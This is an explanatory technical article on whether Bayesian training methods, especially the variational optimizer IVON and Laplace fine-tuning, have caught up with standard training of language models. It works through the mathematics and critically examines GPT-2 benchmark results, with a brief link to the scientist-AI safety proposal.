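# Variational training and Laplace fine-tuning of language models, and whether Bayesian methods are catching up in time for scientist AI

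## Standard training, Bayesian training and the claim of catch-up

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training searches for weights that make the function fit a body of data, such as labelled images or text whose next word a language model has to predict. Standard training ends with one setting of the weights and uses it for every later prediction. Bayesian training instead keeps a probability distribution over settings. Many different settings usually fit the same data about equally well, and if their predictions for a new case disagree, that is a sign that the data are not enough to determine the answer.

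For most of the history of deep learning, Bayesian training took more compute than standard training and was usually less accurate on large networks. Since 2023, several research groups have reported that the gap has narrowed or closed for language models. The claim matters outside statistics because scientist AI, a prominent safety proposal, relies on Bayesian prediction.

### One setting or many

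*Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) compares standard and Bayesian training. Given an input x, a network with weights w assigns each possible answer y a probability P(y | x, w). Standard training looks for the w that makes the observed answers in the training data D as probable as possible, which amounts to maximizing the sum of log P(y | x, w) over the examples in D. The result is a point estimate, a single setting of the weights.

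The Bayesian calculation begins with a prior, P(w), a distribution that expresses which settings are plausible before any data arrive. A common choice is a Gaussian (bell curve) centred on zero for each weight, which favours small weights. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the data:

P(w | D) ∝ P(D | w) · P(w)

The left-hand side is the posterior, the distribution over settings given the data. Engineers routinely add "weight decay", which pulls the weights towards zero during training. Blundell and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to assuming a Gaussian prior and keeping only the most probable setting. Ordinary training therefore often includes a prior already, and Bayesian training differs by keeping the rest of the distribution.

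Posterior averaging makes a prediction by drawing several settings from the posterior and averaging the probabilities they give. Suppose two settings fit a set of medical scans equally well, but on a new scan one gives a 0.95 probability of cancer and the other gives 0.07. Standard training returns one of the two, more or less by accident, and so gives a confident answer. Posterior averaging gives 0.51. Team Approx-Bayes' *Effective Variational Learning with IVON on GPT-2*, a blog post from the group behind the optimizer IVON, uses a similar case to explain why this matters. If the decision threshold is 0.5, cancer predictions of 0.90 and 0.51 lead to the same decision, but the second is close to a random guess.

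Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a network of practical size, because the calculation requires an integral over every possible combination of weights. Two approximations figure in most of the recent work on language models. Variational learning picks a simple family of distributions q, usually an independent Gaussian for each weight, and adjusts the centres and widths to minimize

(expected loss under q) + KL(q ‖ prior)

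where the loss measures misfit to the data and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q has moved from the prior. IVON works on this objective directly. The Laplace approximation starts from weights that somebody has already trained and puts a Gaussian around them, narrow in directions where the loss rises steeply and wide where it is flat. Both replace the true posterior with something much simpler, and much of the argument over these methods turns on how much the replacement loses.

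### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Language models are usually trained in two stages. In pretraining, a model with random weights learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous collection of text. For example, Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, pretrained models with the GPT-2 design on 49.2 billion tokens. Fine-tuning then adapts the pretrained model to a narrower task, often with a few thousand examples. To save memory, many developers freeze the original weights during fine-tuning and train only two small matrices beside each chosen weight matrix, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, used LoRA to adapt a model with 7 billion weights by training only about 6 million added weights.

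Yang and colleagues think the case for Bayesian methods is much clearer in fine-tuning than in pretraining. They argue that large pretrained models already give fairly reliable probabilities, because training on so much data leaves less uncertainty about the weights, whereas fine-tuned models are typically overconfident. Fine-tuning also takes little enough compute to leave room for an extra calculation. This is a sensible view of where the need is greatest, but it also means that success in fine-tuning is only weak evidence that anyone could pretrain a large model by Bayesian means.

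### Reading the scores

Accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right, ignores how confident the model was. Three other scores take the probabilities into account.

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right answer. On questions with two options, a model that always gives each option a probability of 0.5 scores −ln 0.5, or 0.693. Any model with a higher NLL would have scored better by always answering "fifty-fifty". A score of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5% on the right answer, so a model that scores 3 is confidently wrong often enough to outweigh whatever it gets right.

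Yang and colleagues found such a score when they fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on the small version of Winogrande, a common-sense test with two options per question. With standard training, the model answered 67.4% of the questions correctly, well above chance, but had an NLL of 3.15. If almost all of that loss came from the third of the questions it got wrong, the model gave the correct option a typical probability of roughly one in 16,000 on those questions.

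Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures the mismatch between confidence and accuracy. It is computed by sorting predictions into bins by stated confidence, comparing the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers there, and averaging the gaps, with more weight on bins that hold more predictions. A model is well calibrated when events it gives a probability of 80% happen about 80% of the time. The Winogrande model had an ECE of 31.2 percentage points and an accuracy of 67.4%, which implies an average confidence of almost 99% if it was overconfident in every bin. Some papers report ECE as a fraction, so 0.022 and 2.2% are the same result. A model can have a low ECE and still do no better than chance, as the coin flip does by being almost perfectly calibrated, so the papers generally report ECE together with accuracy and NLL.

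The usual score for pretraining is perplexity, the exponential of the NLL per token. Lower is better for both. The coin flip has a perplexity of 2, and a model that spread its probability evenly over 13 candidate tokens at every step would have a perplexity of 13.

### Why a safety proposal depends on this

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scientist AI, a system that explains observations and answers questions without pursuing goals in the world. It would generate theories of the data, weigh them by their posterior probability, and answer questions by averaging over them. One intended use is as a guardrail that estimates the probability that an AI agent's proposed action causes harm, and blocks the action if that probability is too high. An overconfident guardrail is dangerous. If two theories explain the evidence equally well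 and only one implies harm, the guardrail should report the averaged risk, but ordinary training allows a network to put all the probability on either theory. In the short term, Bengio and colleagues would fine-tune an existing model, but their long-term plan is to train one from scratch on a Bayesian objective. The prospects of that plan may depend on whether Bayesian methods can work at the scale of the largest models, which they acknowledge remains to be shown. Their proposed posterior is over theories, not a network's weights, so progress on Bayesian methods for weights supports the plan only indirectly.

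### What researchers believed before 2023

The variational approach predates the rise of deep learning. In 2011, Graves noted in *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* that it had first been proposed for neural networks eighteen years earlier but had not come into widespread use. He attributed this to earlier versions needing exact solutions to integrals that are hard to solve for even the simplest networks. He instead drew random weights from the approximate posterior and estimated the integrals numerically, which works for most network designs. In a speech recognition test with a network of 139,536 weights, learning a Gaussian for every weight gave an error rate of 23.8% in identifying speech sounds, against 27.1% for the point estimate. It also took 384 passes through the training data, compared with 44 for the point estimate.

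That was a real gain in accuracy, but it took almost nine times as many passes, and the network was tiny by later standards. Blundell and colleagues improved the method in 2015 by removing a bias from its gradients, which determine the direction each weight moves in training. Their version doubled the number of parameters, because each weight now needed a centre and a width. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, it did about as well as dropout, which switches off random units during training. *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick* (2015) describes Bayesian methods for weights as attractive in theory but not yet shown to outperform dropout. Noisy gradients had held back the variational methods. Sampling random weights at each step makes the gradient fluctuate, which slows learning.

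*Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles* (Osawa, Swaroop and colleagues, 2019) reported the first convincing result at a respectable scale. Its variational method has updates that resemble those of Adam, the most popular optimizer (the rule by which training adjusts the weights), so it could use techniques already developed for Adam. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, the variational network reached 67.38% accuracy, compared with 66.39% for Adam and 67.79% for SGD, an older and simpler optimizer. Its probabilities were also well calibrated. But a pass through the data took 76 seconds instead of 44, largely because the method needs a separate gradient for every training example, while standard software computes only their average. Shen and colleagues later described this as a doubling of the computation, and called the implementation tricky.

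Meanwhile, several theoretical papers suggested that the problem went beyond engineering. Trippe and Turner (2018), in *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, trained a network with 50 hidden units (the intermediate units between input and output) on a small set of housing data and found that 39 of them had effectively switched off. This happens because the variational objective penalises every weight that departs from the prior. If a unit's outgoing weight settles firmly at zero, the unit no longer affects the output, and all its incoming weights can return to the prior without worsening the fit. Switching units off can therefore improve the objective without explaining the data any better. Trippe and Turner also found that richer approximations could predict worse than cruder ones, although the richest one they tried lacked a noise-reduction technique that the others used,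 so the comparison isn't quite like for like.

Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved a limit that better optimization can't remove. It applies to networks with one hidden layer and an independent Gaussian for each weight. If two clusters of data lie on opposite sides of the origin, then at points between them that are nearer the origin, the variance of the prediction can't exceed the sum of the variances at the two clusters. A network that is confident at both clusters must therefore be nearly as confident in the empty region between them, where it ought to be uncertain. Slower reference methods that come close to the exact posterior did show the extra uncertainty there, so the approximation is the cause. In networks with two or more hidden layers, independent Gaussians can give any desired pattern of average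 prediction and variance, but in the paper's experiments variational training could still fail to find good ones.

The problem seemed to get worse in wider networks. *Wide Mean-Field Variational Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (2021) proves that as the number of hidden units grows without limit, the penalty outweighs the data and pushes the output weights to zero. *Variational Inference of overparameterized Bayesian Neural Networks* (Huix, Durmus and colleagues, 2022) finds the same imbalance in very wide two-layer networks and shows that the two terms balance properly only if the penalty is rescaled according to the ratio of observations to neurons. This fix is workable, but it changes the relative weight that Bayes' rule gives to the prior and the data.

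None of these results proves that variational learning must fail on a large language model, since the theorems concern shallow or infinitely wide networks and Trippe and Turner's experiments used small datasets. But together with disappointing results in practice and a separate dispute over whether posteriors need artificial sharpening, they contributed to the belief that Bayesian deep learning has to give up accuracy to get good uncertainty estimates. Shen and colleagues report that this belief is common and set out to refute it.

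### Four distances

"Catching up" can refer to accuracy at equal model size, the computing resources needed, the scale reached, or adoption. A Bayesian method may match standard training on one of these and trail badly on another, so it helps to consider them separately.

Accuracy at equal size compares the predictions of a Bayesian network with those of a standard network of the same design trained on the same data. The result depends on how the standard network was trained. On ImageNet, the Bayesian network of Osawa and colleagues scored a point higher than a network trained with Adam and 0.4 points lower than one trained with SGD, so one could report the same run as a win or a narrow loss. For language models the usual baseline is AdamW, a variant of Adam that handles weight decay separately.

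Headline comparisons of Bayesian and standard training leave out some of the resources a method needs. Training time depends on the number of passes through the data, which was high for Graves's method, and the time per pass, which was high for Osawa's. Memory also matters, as does the compute needed to use the trained model. Posterior averaging runs the network once for each sampled setting of the weights, and Shen and colleagues averaged over 64 samples in their image experiments. A claim that training takes the same resources as AdamW therefore leaves out the extra compute for each prediction.

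Bayesian training has scaled from about 140,000 weights in Graves's 2011 work to 773 million in 2024, when Shen and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model from scratch. Standard models also grew over those years, and the relevant measure for scientist AI is how far Bayesian models are from the largest standard models at any given time. It also matters which weights the posterior covers, since a Bayesian treatment of 6 million LoRA weights attached to a model with 7 billion weights does not give a posterior over all 7 billion.

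Of the gaps between Bayesian and standard training, adoption is the one that better results do least to close. In 2023, Yang and colleagues observed that Bayesian language models had not caught on, much as Graves had observed of variational networks in 2011. They suggested that cost was one reason and the decent calibration of pretrained models another. Software is a further obstacle. The Team Approx-Bayes post says that its author began this line of work in 2014 and was convinced by 2020 that the algorithm should work, but could not find people to write an implementation good enough to replace Adam. A simple version won a competition in 2021, and the group spent two more years making it reliable before publishing.

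## How the variational optimizer IVON works

IVON stands for Improved Variational Online Newton. It learns a Gaussian distribution for every weight while it trains a network, and each step takes about as much computation as a step of Adam. The name comes from Newton's method, which minimizes a function by taking steps based on its slope divided by its curvature. IVON also uses this curvature to work out how uncertain each weight is.

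### The objective

In the notation of Shen and colleagues, variational learning minimizes

λ · E_q[ℓ(θ)] + KL(q ‖ p)

Here θ is a setting of the weights, ℓ(θ) is the average loss per training example, p is the prior, and E_q means the average over settings drawn from q. IVON takes q to be a Gaussian with one mean m and one variance σ² per weight, and no correlations between weights. Describing q for a network with 100 million weights takes 200 million numbers. Including every pairwise correlation would add about 5,000 trillion more.

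λ is the effective sample size, which sets how strongly the data outweigh the prior. It's needed because ℓ is an average and doesn't grow with the number of examples. If λ equals the number of examples N and ℓ is the negative log-likelihood, then λ · ℓ(θ) is the total loss over the data. *Information Geometry of Variational Bayes* (Khan, 2025) cites a 1988 result that the exact posterior minimizes this objective if q may take any shape. IVON restricts q to one kind of Gaussian, so the best it can reach is the Gaussian of that kind closest to the exact posterior in KL divergence. The standard setting is λ = N. A larger value gives a narrower posterior than Bayes' rule prescribes, and a smaller value gives a wider one.

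*Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) divides the objective by λ, which leaves the average loss under q plus KL/λ. As λ grows, the KL penalty fades and q shrinks towards a single setting of the weights, so the objective approaches the ordinary training loss.

### Curvature as a measure of uncertainty

A network with a single weight shows why curvature matters. Let its average loss be ℓ(θ) = 2θ². The slope is 4θ, and the curvature, which is the rate at which the slope changes, is 4 everywhere. With λ = 100 and a prior that favours no value over any other, the posterior is proportional to exp(−100 · 2θ²). This is a Gaussian centred on 0 with 1/σ² = 400, which is λ times the curvature, so σ = 0.05. Lower curvature would give a wider posterior, because more values of the weight would fit almost as well as the best one.

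A Gaussian prior centred on zero adds a constant to the curvature. If δ is the strength of the weight decay, the matching prior has variance 1/(λδ), and the width becomes

σ = 1/√(λ(h + δ))

where h is the curvature of the loss. An optimizer that keeps track of h for each weight therefore has the width of the posterior as well.

In a real network the curvature varies from place to place, and training has to find both m and σ step by step. Ordinary gradients work poorly for this because the effect of a step in m depends on σ. Moving m by 0.01 hardly changes a Gaussian with σ = 1, but it shifts one with σ = 0.001 by ten standard deviations. Natural gradients correct for this because they measure a step by how much it changes the distribution. Khan shows that, for a broad class of distributions that includes Gaussians, any solution of the variational objective must satisfy an equation in terms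 of natural gradients. He expects methods that don't use them to learn more slowly.

*Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability* (2025) gives the updates that follow for a Gaussian q. They make up an algorithm called Variational Online Newton, or VON. Leaving out weight decay, they are

h ← β2 · h + (1 − β2) · (average curvature under q)

m ← m − α · (average gradient under q) / h

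where α is the learning rate and β2, a number between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the running average h changes. On the one-weight problem, a full step (α = 1, β2 = 0) sets h to 4 and takes m from 1 to 1 − 4/4 = 0, which is the exact posterior. Khan proves that this happens whenever the exact posterior belongs to the same family as q. For a neural network it doesn't, and the updates have to run many times.

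### What VON and VOGN required

VON is hard to run on a large network because it needs the second derivative of the loss for every weight. Training software computes gradients efficiently but has no comparably efficient way to compute these second derivatives. The loss of a neural network also curves downwards in places, which makes some second derivatives negative. These can push h below zero, and the formula for σ then requires the square root of a negative number.

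Osawa and colleagues ran Variational Online Gauss–Newton (VOGN) on ImageNet in 2019. *Federated Learning with Uncertainty and Personalization via Efficient Second-order Optimization* (2024) explains that VOGN replaces the second derivative with a Gauss–Newton approximation that is always positive. VOGN computes this approximation by squaring the gradient of each training example separately and averaging the squares.

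Those separate gradients made the method slow on ImageNet. Training processes the data in minibatches, small groups of examples, and standard software returns only the average gradient of each group. Suppose a minibatch holds two examples whose gradients for some weight are 3 and −3. The square of their average is 0, but VOGN needs the average of their squares, which is 9. The software can't calculate that from the average gradient, so it has to keep each example's gradient separate.

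IVON removes this requirement. According to Shen and colleagues, it adapts a 2020 method by Lin and colleagues that estimates curvature from the ordinary minibatch gradient and uses a correction term to keep the estimate valid. Shen and colleagues added the practical adjustments that large networks need.

### One step of IVON beside Adam

Khan and Team Approx-Bayes both explain IVON by comparing it with Adam or its close relative RMSprop. The table follows the full algorithm in *Variational Learning Induces Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025), but omits a small adjustment that both optimizers make to g in the early steps because g starts at zero and would otherwise be too small.

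| | Adam | IVON |
|---|---|---|
| Choose weights | current θ | draw θ from a Gaussian with mean m and width σ |
| Compute the gradient | ĝ at θ | ĝ at the drawn θ |
| Estimate the scale | ĝ² | ĥ = ĝ · (θ − m)/σ² |
| Average the gradients | g ← β1·g + (1 − β1)·ĝ | the same |
| Average the scale | v ← β2·v + (1 − β2)·ĝ² | h ← β2·h + (1 − β2)·ĥ + ½(1 − β2)²(h − ĥ)²/(h + δ) |
| Move | θ ← θ − α·g/√v | m ← m − α·(g + δm)/(h + δ) |
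| Update the width | none | σ ← 1/√(λ(h + δ)) |

Take the one-weight problem again, with λ = 100 and δ = 0. Suppose training has reached m = 1 and h has the correct value of 4, so σ = 0.05. IVON draws a random weight from this Gaussian, say θ = 1.05, where the gradient is 4.2. Adam would have used the gradient at m = 1, which is 4.

To estimate the curvature, IVON multiplies the gradient by the displacement from the mean and divides by the variance, which gives 4.2 × 0.05/0.0025 = 84. This is far from the true value of 4, but a draw of 0.95 is just as likely and gives 3.8 × (−0.05)/0.0025 = −76. The average of the two estimates is 4. If the gradient were the same on both sides of the mean, the two products would cancel, so the average comes from the change in gradient, which is the curvature. By Stein's identity, the expected value of the estimate equals the average curvature under q for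 any smooth loss, as long as the noise is Gaussian.

Adam squares the gradient instead. On the same problem, the squared gradient is 16 at θ = 1 and 0.16 at θ = 0.1, although the curvature is 4 at both points. Adam's v measures how large recent gradients have been, which is useful for choosing step sizes but is a poor basis for a posterior width.

IVON then updates h, its running average of the curvature, which a single bad draw can turn negative. If a draw of 0.95 gives a curvature estimate of −76, and new estimates get a weight of 0.1 (β2 = 0.9), the average goes from 4 to 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (−76) = −4. With h at −4, there is no valid σ, and the next step would move m uphill. The last term in the update prevents this by adding ½ × 0.1² × (4 + 76)²/4 = 8, which returns h to 4.

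The update keeps a positive h + δ positive for any estimate, not just the one in this example. If a is the old value of h + δ and c is the change that the ordinary average would make, the new value is a + c + c²/(2a), which equals (a² + (a + c)²)/(2a). Both terms in the numerator are squares, so when a is positive, the new value is at least a/2, however wild the estimate.

IVON then moves the mean, dividing the gradient by the curvature without taking a square root as Adam does. With α = 1, momentum off and the first draw of 1.05, the mean moves from 1 to 1 − 4.2/4 = −0.05, which is one posterior width from the bottom of the valley. Adam's first step on this problem would have length α whatever the slope, because g/√v is then 1 or −1. Finally, IVON recomputes σ from h.

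IVON stores m, g and h between steps, and Adam stores θ, g and v, so both keep the same number of values. IVON's main extra work is drawing the random weights, which *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference* (2026) reports takes about 1% of the computation. A user can switch from Adam to IVON by changing a few lines of code. IVON can also average over several draws per step, which makes the estimates less noisy, but each extra draw requires another gradient.

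### Why the curvature average must move slowly

The correction term keeps h valid, but because it is a square, it can only push h up. If the draw in the example had been 1.05 instead of 0.95, the ordinary average would have taken h to 12 and the correction would have raised it to 20. The mean of the two results, 4 and 20, is 12, which is three times the true curvature, so the posterior would be too narrow.

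A β2 very close to 1 nearly eliminates this bias. At β2 = 0.99999, the two draws move h up or down by 0.0008, and the correction adds only 0.00000008. The slow average also smooths out the noise. A single estimate in this example has a standard deviation of about 80. If we ignore the correction and hold m and σ fixed, the running average has a standard deviation of about 18 at β2 = 0.9, but only about 0.2 at β2 = 0.99999. Since h is about 4 here, only the larger β2 gives a usable estimate.

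Almost all of the noise in this example comes from the slope. At the minimum, m = 0, draws of 0.05 and −0.05 both give a curvature estimate of exactly 4. At m = 1 the slope is steep and the small perturbation hardly changes it, so the information about curvature is in a small difference between two large numbers. A larger λ makes this worse by shrinking σ. With λ = 10,000 instead of 100, σ falls to 0.005 and the estimates become 804 and −796. In a real network, the choice of minibatch and the perturbations of all the other weights also add noise.

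Team Approx-Bayes recommends a β2 very close to 1 and a much larger learning rate for m than for h. The team also warns in its post that training can diverge on smaller transformers (the network design behind most language models) if β2 is lower.

### Starting values and clipping

At β2 = 0.99999, the average moves so slowly that the initial value h0 still has about 90% of the weight in h after 10,000 steps. A bad h0 can therefore spoil much or all of a training run.

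The initial σ can depend heavily on h0. If λ is 50,000 and δ is negligible, the formula for σ gives an initial value of about 0.006 when h0 is 0.5 and about 0.14 when h0 is 0.001. A σ of 0.14 is much larger than many of the weights in a typical network, so IVON computes its gradients on networks that are mostly noise.

The same h0 could be harmless on a larger dataset. With billions of training tokens, λ can be far larger, and a λ of ten billion would reduce the initial σ for h0 = 0.001 to about 0.0003. The safe values of h0 therefore depend on λ, and anyone who applies IVON to a new problem has to consider the two together. *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference* also warns that some of IVON's settings need careful configuration.

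The initial value h0 also affects the step size, since IVON divides by h + δ. An option multiplies the learning rate by h0 + δ, which cancels the division at the start and makes the first steps about the same size as in plain gradient descent. The Team Approx-Bayes post adds that h should never start at zero. With little weight decay, starting at zero would make both the step and σ very large.

Transformers need a further safeguard, so Shen and colleagues clip the gradients, capping unusually large values before they can affect the weights. Without a cap, errors can grow quickly. In the one-weight problem, if h were 1 instead of the correct 4, a full step would take m from 1 to −3, and the next would take it to 9. Adam has some built-in protection because a sudden large gradient also increases v, which shortens the step. IVON's h follows the curvature rather than the size of the gradient,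 so it does little to shorten the step when a gradient is unusually large. Clipping is also common in ordinary language-model training, so needing it is not much of a disadvantage for IVON, but it does add another setting to choose.

Users can't yet calculate safe settings for IVON in advance and have to find them by trial and error. For plain gradient descent on a quadratic loss, training diverges once the curvature exceeds 2 divided by the learning rate. In networks trained with Adam, the curvature, adjusted for Adam's separate step size for each weight, typically settles near this limit. *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability* measured the same quantity in small networks trained with IVON and found that it stayed consistently below the limit. This is encouraging because it means that the random perturbations steer training away from sharp valleys. But the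 paper doesn't give an exact limit for IVON, because m and h influence each other at every step and any calculation would have to treat them jointly.

### Divergence on a network with 83 weights

The worst result for IVON comes from a very small experiment. In *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)*, Herbrich, Schlosser and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 83 weights to fit a curve through 200 noisy points. They repeated this on 20 datasets, each generated from a different random curve. IVON diverged on 14 of them and returned no valid numbers. On the other six, its median negative log-likelihood outside the range of the training data was 2.11. DMA produced a valid result on all 20, with a median of 0.79.

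Herbrich and colleagues invented DMA, which computes approximate posteriors by passing Gaussian messages between the parts of a network. It needs no learning rate, so the paper's case for it rests partly on how hard the alternatives are to tune. Their stake in that comparison doesn't make the result wrong, but it is a reason to look closely at how they ran IVON.

IVON's settings came from a grid search on one dataset and were then used for all 20. The chosen learning rate was 0.6, the second highest of the eight tried. It worked very well on the tuning dataset, where IVON scored −0.40 outside the training range after 2,000 passes, compared with 0.54 for DMA and a best possible score of about −0.69. But a learning rate that suits one curve may well be too high for another, and a search that scored each combination on several datasets might have picked a safer one.

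The small number of steps is a bigger problem. Herbrich and colleagues used no minibatches, so each pass through the data was a single update, and the 20-dataset test stopped after 500 updates. They chose a β2 of 0.9999, which means the initial value h0 still had about 95% of the weight in the curvature average at the end of the test. IVON therefore relied heavily on h0, but the paper doesn't report its value. It also doesn't report λ or mention clipping. Leaving out h0 and λ is a serious omission because together they set how noisy the early gradients are.

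The paper also shows signs of carelessness. It describes IVON as averaging squared gradients, which Adam does and IVON was designed to avoid. It gives the grid size as 128 combinations in one place and 160 in another, and a later appendix refers to a search over 54, of which only one converged.

Herbrich and colleagues also argue that the noise in IVON's gradients would be worse in larger networks, and say there is no evidence that the instability improves with scale. This is hard to reconcile with the 773-million-weight GPT-2 model that Shen and colleagues had trained with IVON two years earlier. But Shen's team had spent years making the optimizer stable and knew which settings to use. The 14 failures are decent evidence that IVON can diverge when someone without that experience tunes it on one problem and then uses it on another of the same kind. They are much weaker evidence that the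 method itself is unsound. A rerun with λ and h0 reported, more updates and a lower learning rate would help show whether the settings or the method caused the failures.

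## What IVON achieved when training GPT-2 models from scratch

The best evidence for IVON comes from a model about nine million times larger than the 83-weight network on which Herbrich and colleagues saw it diverge. In 2024, Shen and colleagues trained GPT-2 models of three sizes from scratch, once with IVON and once with AdamW. IVON reached slightly lower perplexity at every size, but took about a fifth longer at the two sizes for which they published times. Its lead is so small that the comparison depends heavily on how they set up AdamW.

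### Three models trained on OpenWebText

All six runs used the GPT-2 design, with 125, 355 or 773 million weights, and learned from OpenWebText, an open collection of web pages. Each training step processed a batch of 480 passages of about 1,000 tokens. After 100,000 steps a model had processed 49.2 billion tokens and had gone through the collection several times. The runs took up to three days on eight A100 GPUs, Nvidia's data-centre chips. IVON used a single random weight sample for each gradient. Every 1,000 steps, Shen and colleagues measured perplexity on text they had held back from training. The final scores were:

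| Weights | AdamW perplexity | IVON perplexity | IVON's gain (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 18.1 | 17.9 | 0.011 |
| 355 million | 14.5 | 14.1 | 0.028 |
| 773 million | 13.0 | 12.6 | 0.031 |

The last column is the difference in NLL, whose unit is the nat, and equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two perplexities. A gain of 0.031 nats means that the IVON model gave the right token a probability about 3% higher on average. (Averaging the predictions of more than eight sampled weight settings lowered perplexity very slightly further.)

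These gains are small but not trivial. With AdamW, increasing the model from 355 to 773 million weights lowered the loss by 0.109 nats, so switching to IVON at 355 million gave about a quarter of the benefit of more than doubling the model's size. The gain at 125 million is less impressive. Shen and colleagues report perplexity to one decimal place, so the true gain could be from 0.006 to 0.017 nats.

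### The extra training time

Shen and colleagues call IVON's computational costs "nearly identical" to Adam's. Their appendix supports this for a small image network, which took 0.38 hours to train with either optimizer, but not for GPT-2. With 125 million weights, GPT-2 took 15.0 hours to train with AdamW and 18.5 with IVON, which is 23% longer. With 355 million, it took 37.5 and 44.7 hours, which is 19% longer. IVON also used more memory than AdamW, at 23.2 gigabytes versus 21.8 on the smaller model and 27.7 versus 23.7 on the larger one. The appendix has no figures for the model with 773 million weights. Khan nevertheless described the runtimes as "almost the same" in 2025, though Team Approx-Bayes acknowledges in its post that IVON is slightly slower on GPT-2 and attributes this to the random sampling.

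Shen and colleagues also suspect that their code was inefficient, and *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* likewise attributes most of the overhead to how the software does the sampling. This is plausible because drawing one random number per weight takes very little computation compared with computing a gradient over the roughly 490,000 tokens in a batch. *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* (2025) measured much smaller overheads when training models that answer questions about images, from 0.8% for one model to 4.2% for a larger one. Part of the 4.2% arose because the larger model had to use smaller batches with IVON. The 23% overhead in the GPT-2 runs is therefore probably not a permanent feature of variational learning.

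The extra time matters because Shen and colleagues compared the two optimizers after equal numbers of steps. In the 18.5 hours that IVON needed at 125 million weights, AdamW could have taken about 123,000 steps instead of 100,000. It would have matched IVON if those additional steps had lowered its loss by 0.011 nats. At 355 million weights, AdamW would have needed to lower its loss by 0.028 nats with 19% more steps, which is much harder. So with equal training time, IVON may well only match or trail AdamW on the smallest model, but it probably keeps a smaller lead on the middle one.

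The published training curves can't settle this. For both optimizers, the learning rate fell gradually to zero at step 100,000, and loss usually falls quickly near the end of such a schedule. A run stopped early therefore looks worse than one scheduled to end at that step. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* that the ranking of two optimizers can even reverse as the learning rate falls. A fair test would need a new AdamW run with a 123,000-step schedule.

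An optimizer that takes longer per step can still have an advantage when runtime is equal. *Optimization Benchmark for Diffusion Models on Dynamical Systems* (2025) tested Muon and SOAP, two newer optimizers that treat the weights as whole matrices instead of scaling each one separately. After the same number of steps, both had a loss 18% lower than AdamW's, but a pass through the data took 1.45 times as long with Muon and 1.72 times as long with SOAP. With equal runtime, their advantage was considerably smaller, but both still reached a lower final loss than AdamW.

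### AdamW's borrowed settings

Shen and colleagues searched for IVON's settings on a smaller model and then gave each of the three model sizes its own learning rate (0.3, 0.2 and 0.15). For AdamW, they took the settings from a 2024 paper by Liu and colleagues instead of running a search, and they state only one learning rate, 0.0006.

This was an unlucky choice of source because Wen and colleagues later showed that its AdamW recipe, which goes back to GPT-3, was poorly tuned. On a model with 100 million weights, changing the learning rate alone let AdamW reach the same loss up to twice as fast. Liu and colleagues had claimed the same twofold speedup over AdamW for Sophia, their new optimizer, which also estimates curvature. When Wen and colleagues tuned eleven optimizers with equal care, none was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. Those that scale each weight separately, as IVON does,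 were on average less than 1.2 times as fast.

Sophia also did badly in a second benchmark, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi, 2025), which trained models with 124 million weights. It failed to beat AdamW even in short runs, where most of the other new optimizers succeeded, and it diverged in longer runs. These results show that a curvature-based optimizer can look very good against this baseline and then lose its advantage against a better one. They don't show that IVON would fail too, since the two methods estimate curvature differently.

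Shen and colleagues also borrowed the customary value of 0.95 for AdamW's averaging constant β2. When Semenov and colleagues retuned AdamW for runs of 16.8 billion tokens, they found that 0.999 worked better, and they recommend raising β2 further as training gets longer. The GPT-2 runs were about three times that length.

It's hard to say how much these settings hurt AdamW in the GPT-2 runs, because the benchmarks used newer model designs and different text. Shen and colleagues also trained their smallest model on almost 400 tokens per weight, about 20 times the ratio that Wen and colleagues take as the standard for efficient training, and a low learning rate may do less harm in such a long run. But IVON's leads are small. If better settings had let AdamW reach its final loss in 50,000 steps, it would have had another 50,000 to lower that loss by the 0.011 nats needed to match IVON on the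 smallest model, or the 0.031 needed on the largest. That would probably have been enough to erase IVON's lead at 125 million weights, and it might have erased the other two.

The comparison between IVON and AdamW was uneven because Shen and colleagues searched for good settings only for IVON. Not every choice put AdamW at a disadvantage, though. They lowered both learning rates to zero after finding that this helped both optimizers, and they say that better settings for IVON may exist.

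The uneven tuning also makes IVON's larger gains on larger models hard to interpret. Wen and colleagues found the opposite trend for optimizers such as Muon and SOAP, whose speed advantage over AdamW fell from 1.4 times at 100 million weights to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. It would be good for variational learning if IVON escaped this pattern, but its growing gains could also come from adjusting the learning rate to each model size for IVON and not for AdamW.

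### Repeated text and repeated runs

IVON's lead over AdamW seems to come from better optimization rather than from less memorisation. The models went through OpenWebText several times, so they had some opportunity to memorise it, and IVON's random perturbations make that harder. But a method that won by preventing memorisation would normally fit its training text less closely, and the IVON models ended with a training loss as low as the AdamW models' or lower. IVON's lead is therefore more likely to carry over to a run where every passage is new. However, if the lead comes from better optimization, the worry about tuning is stronger, because a better learning rate for AdamW would bring the same kind of improvement.

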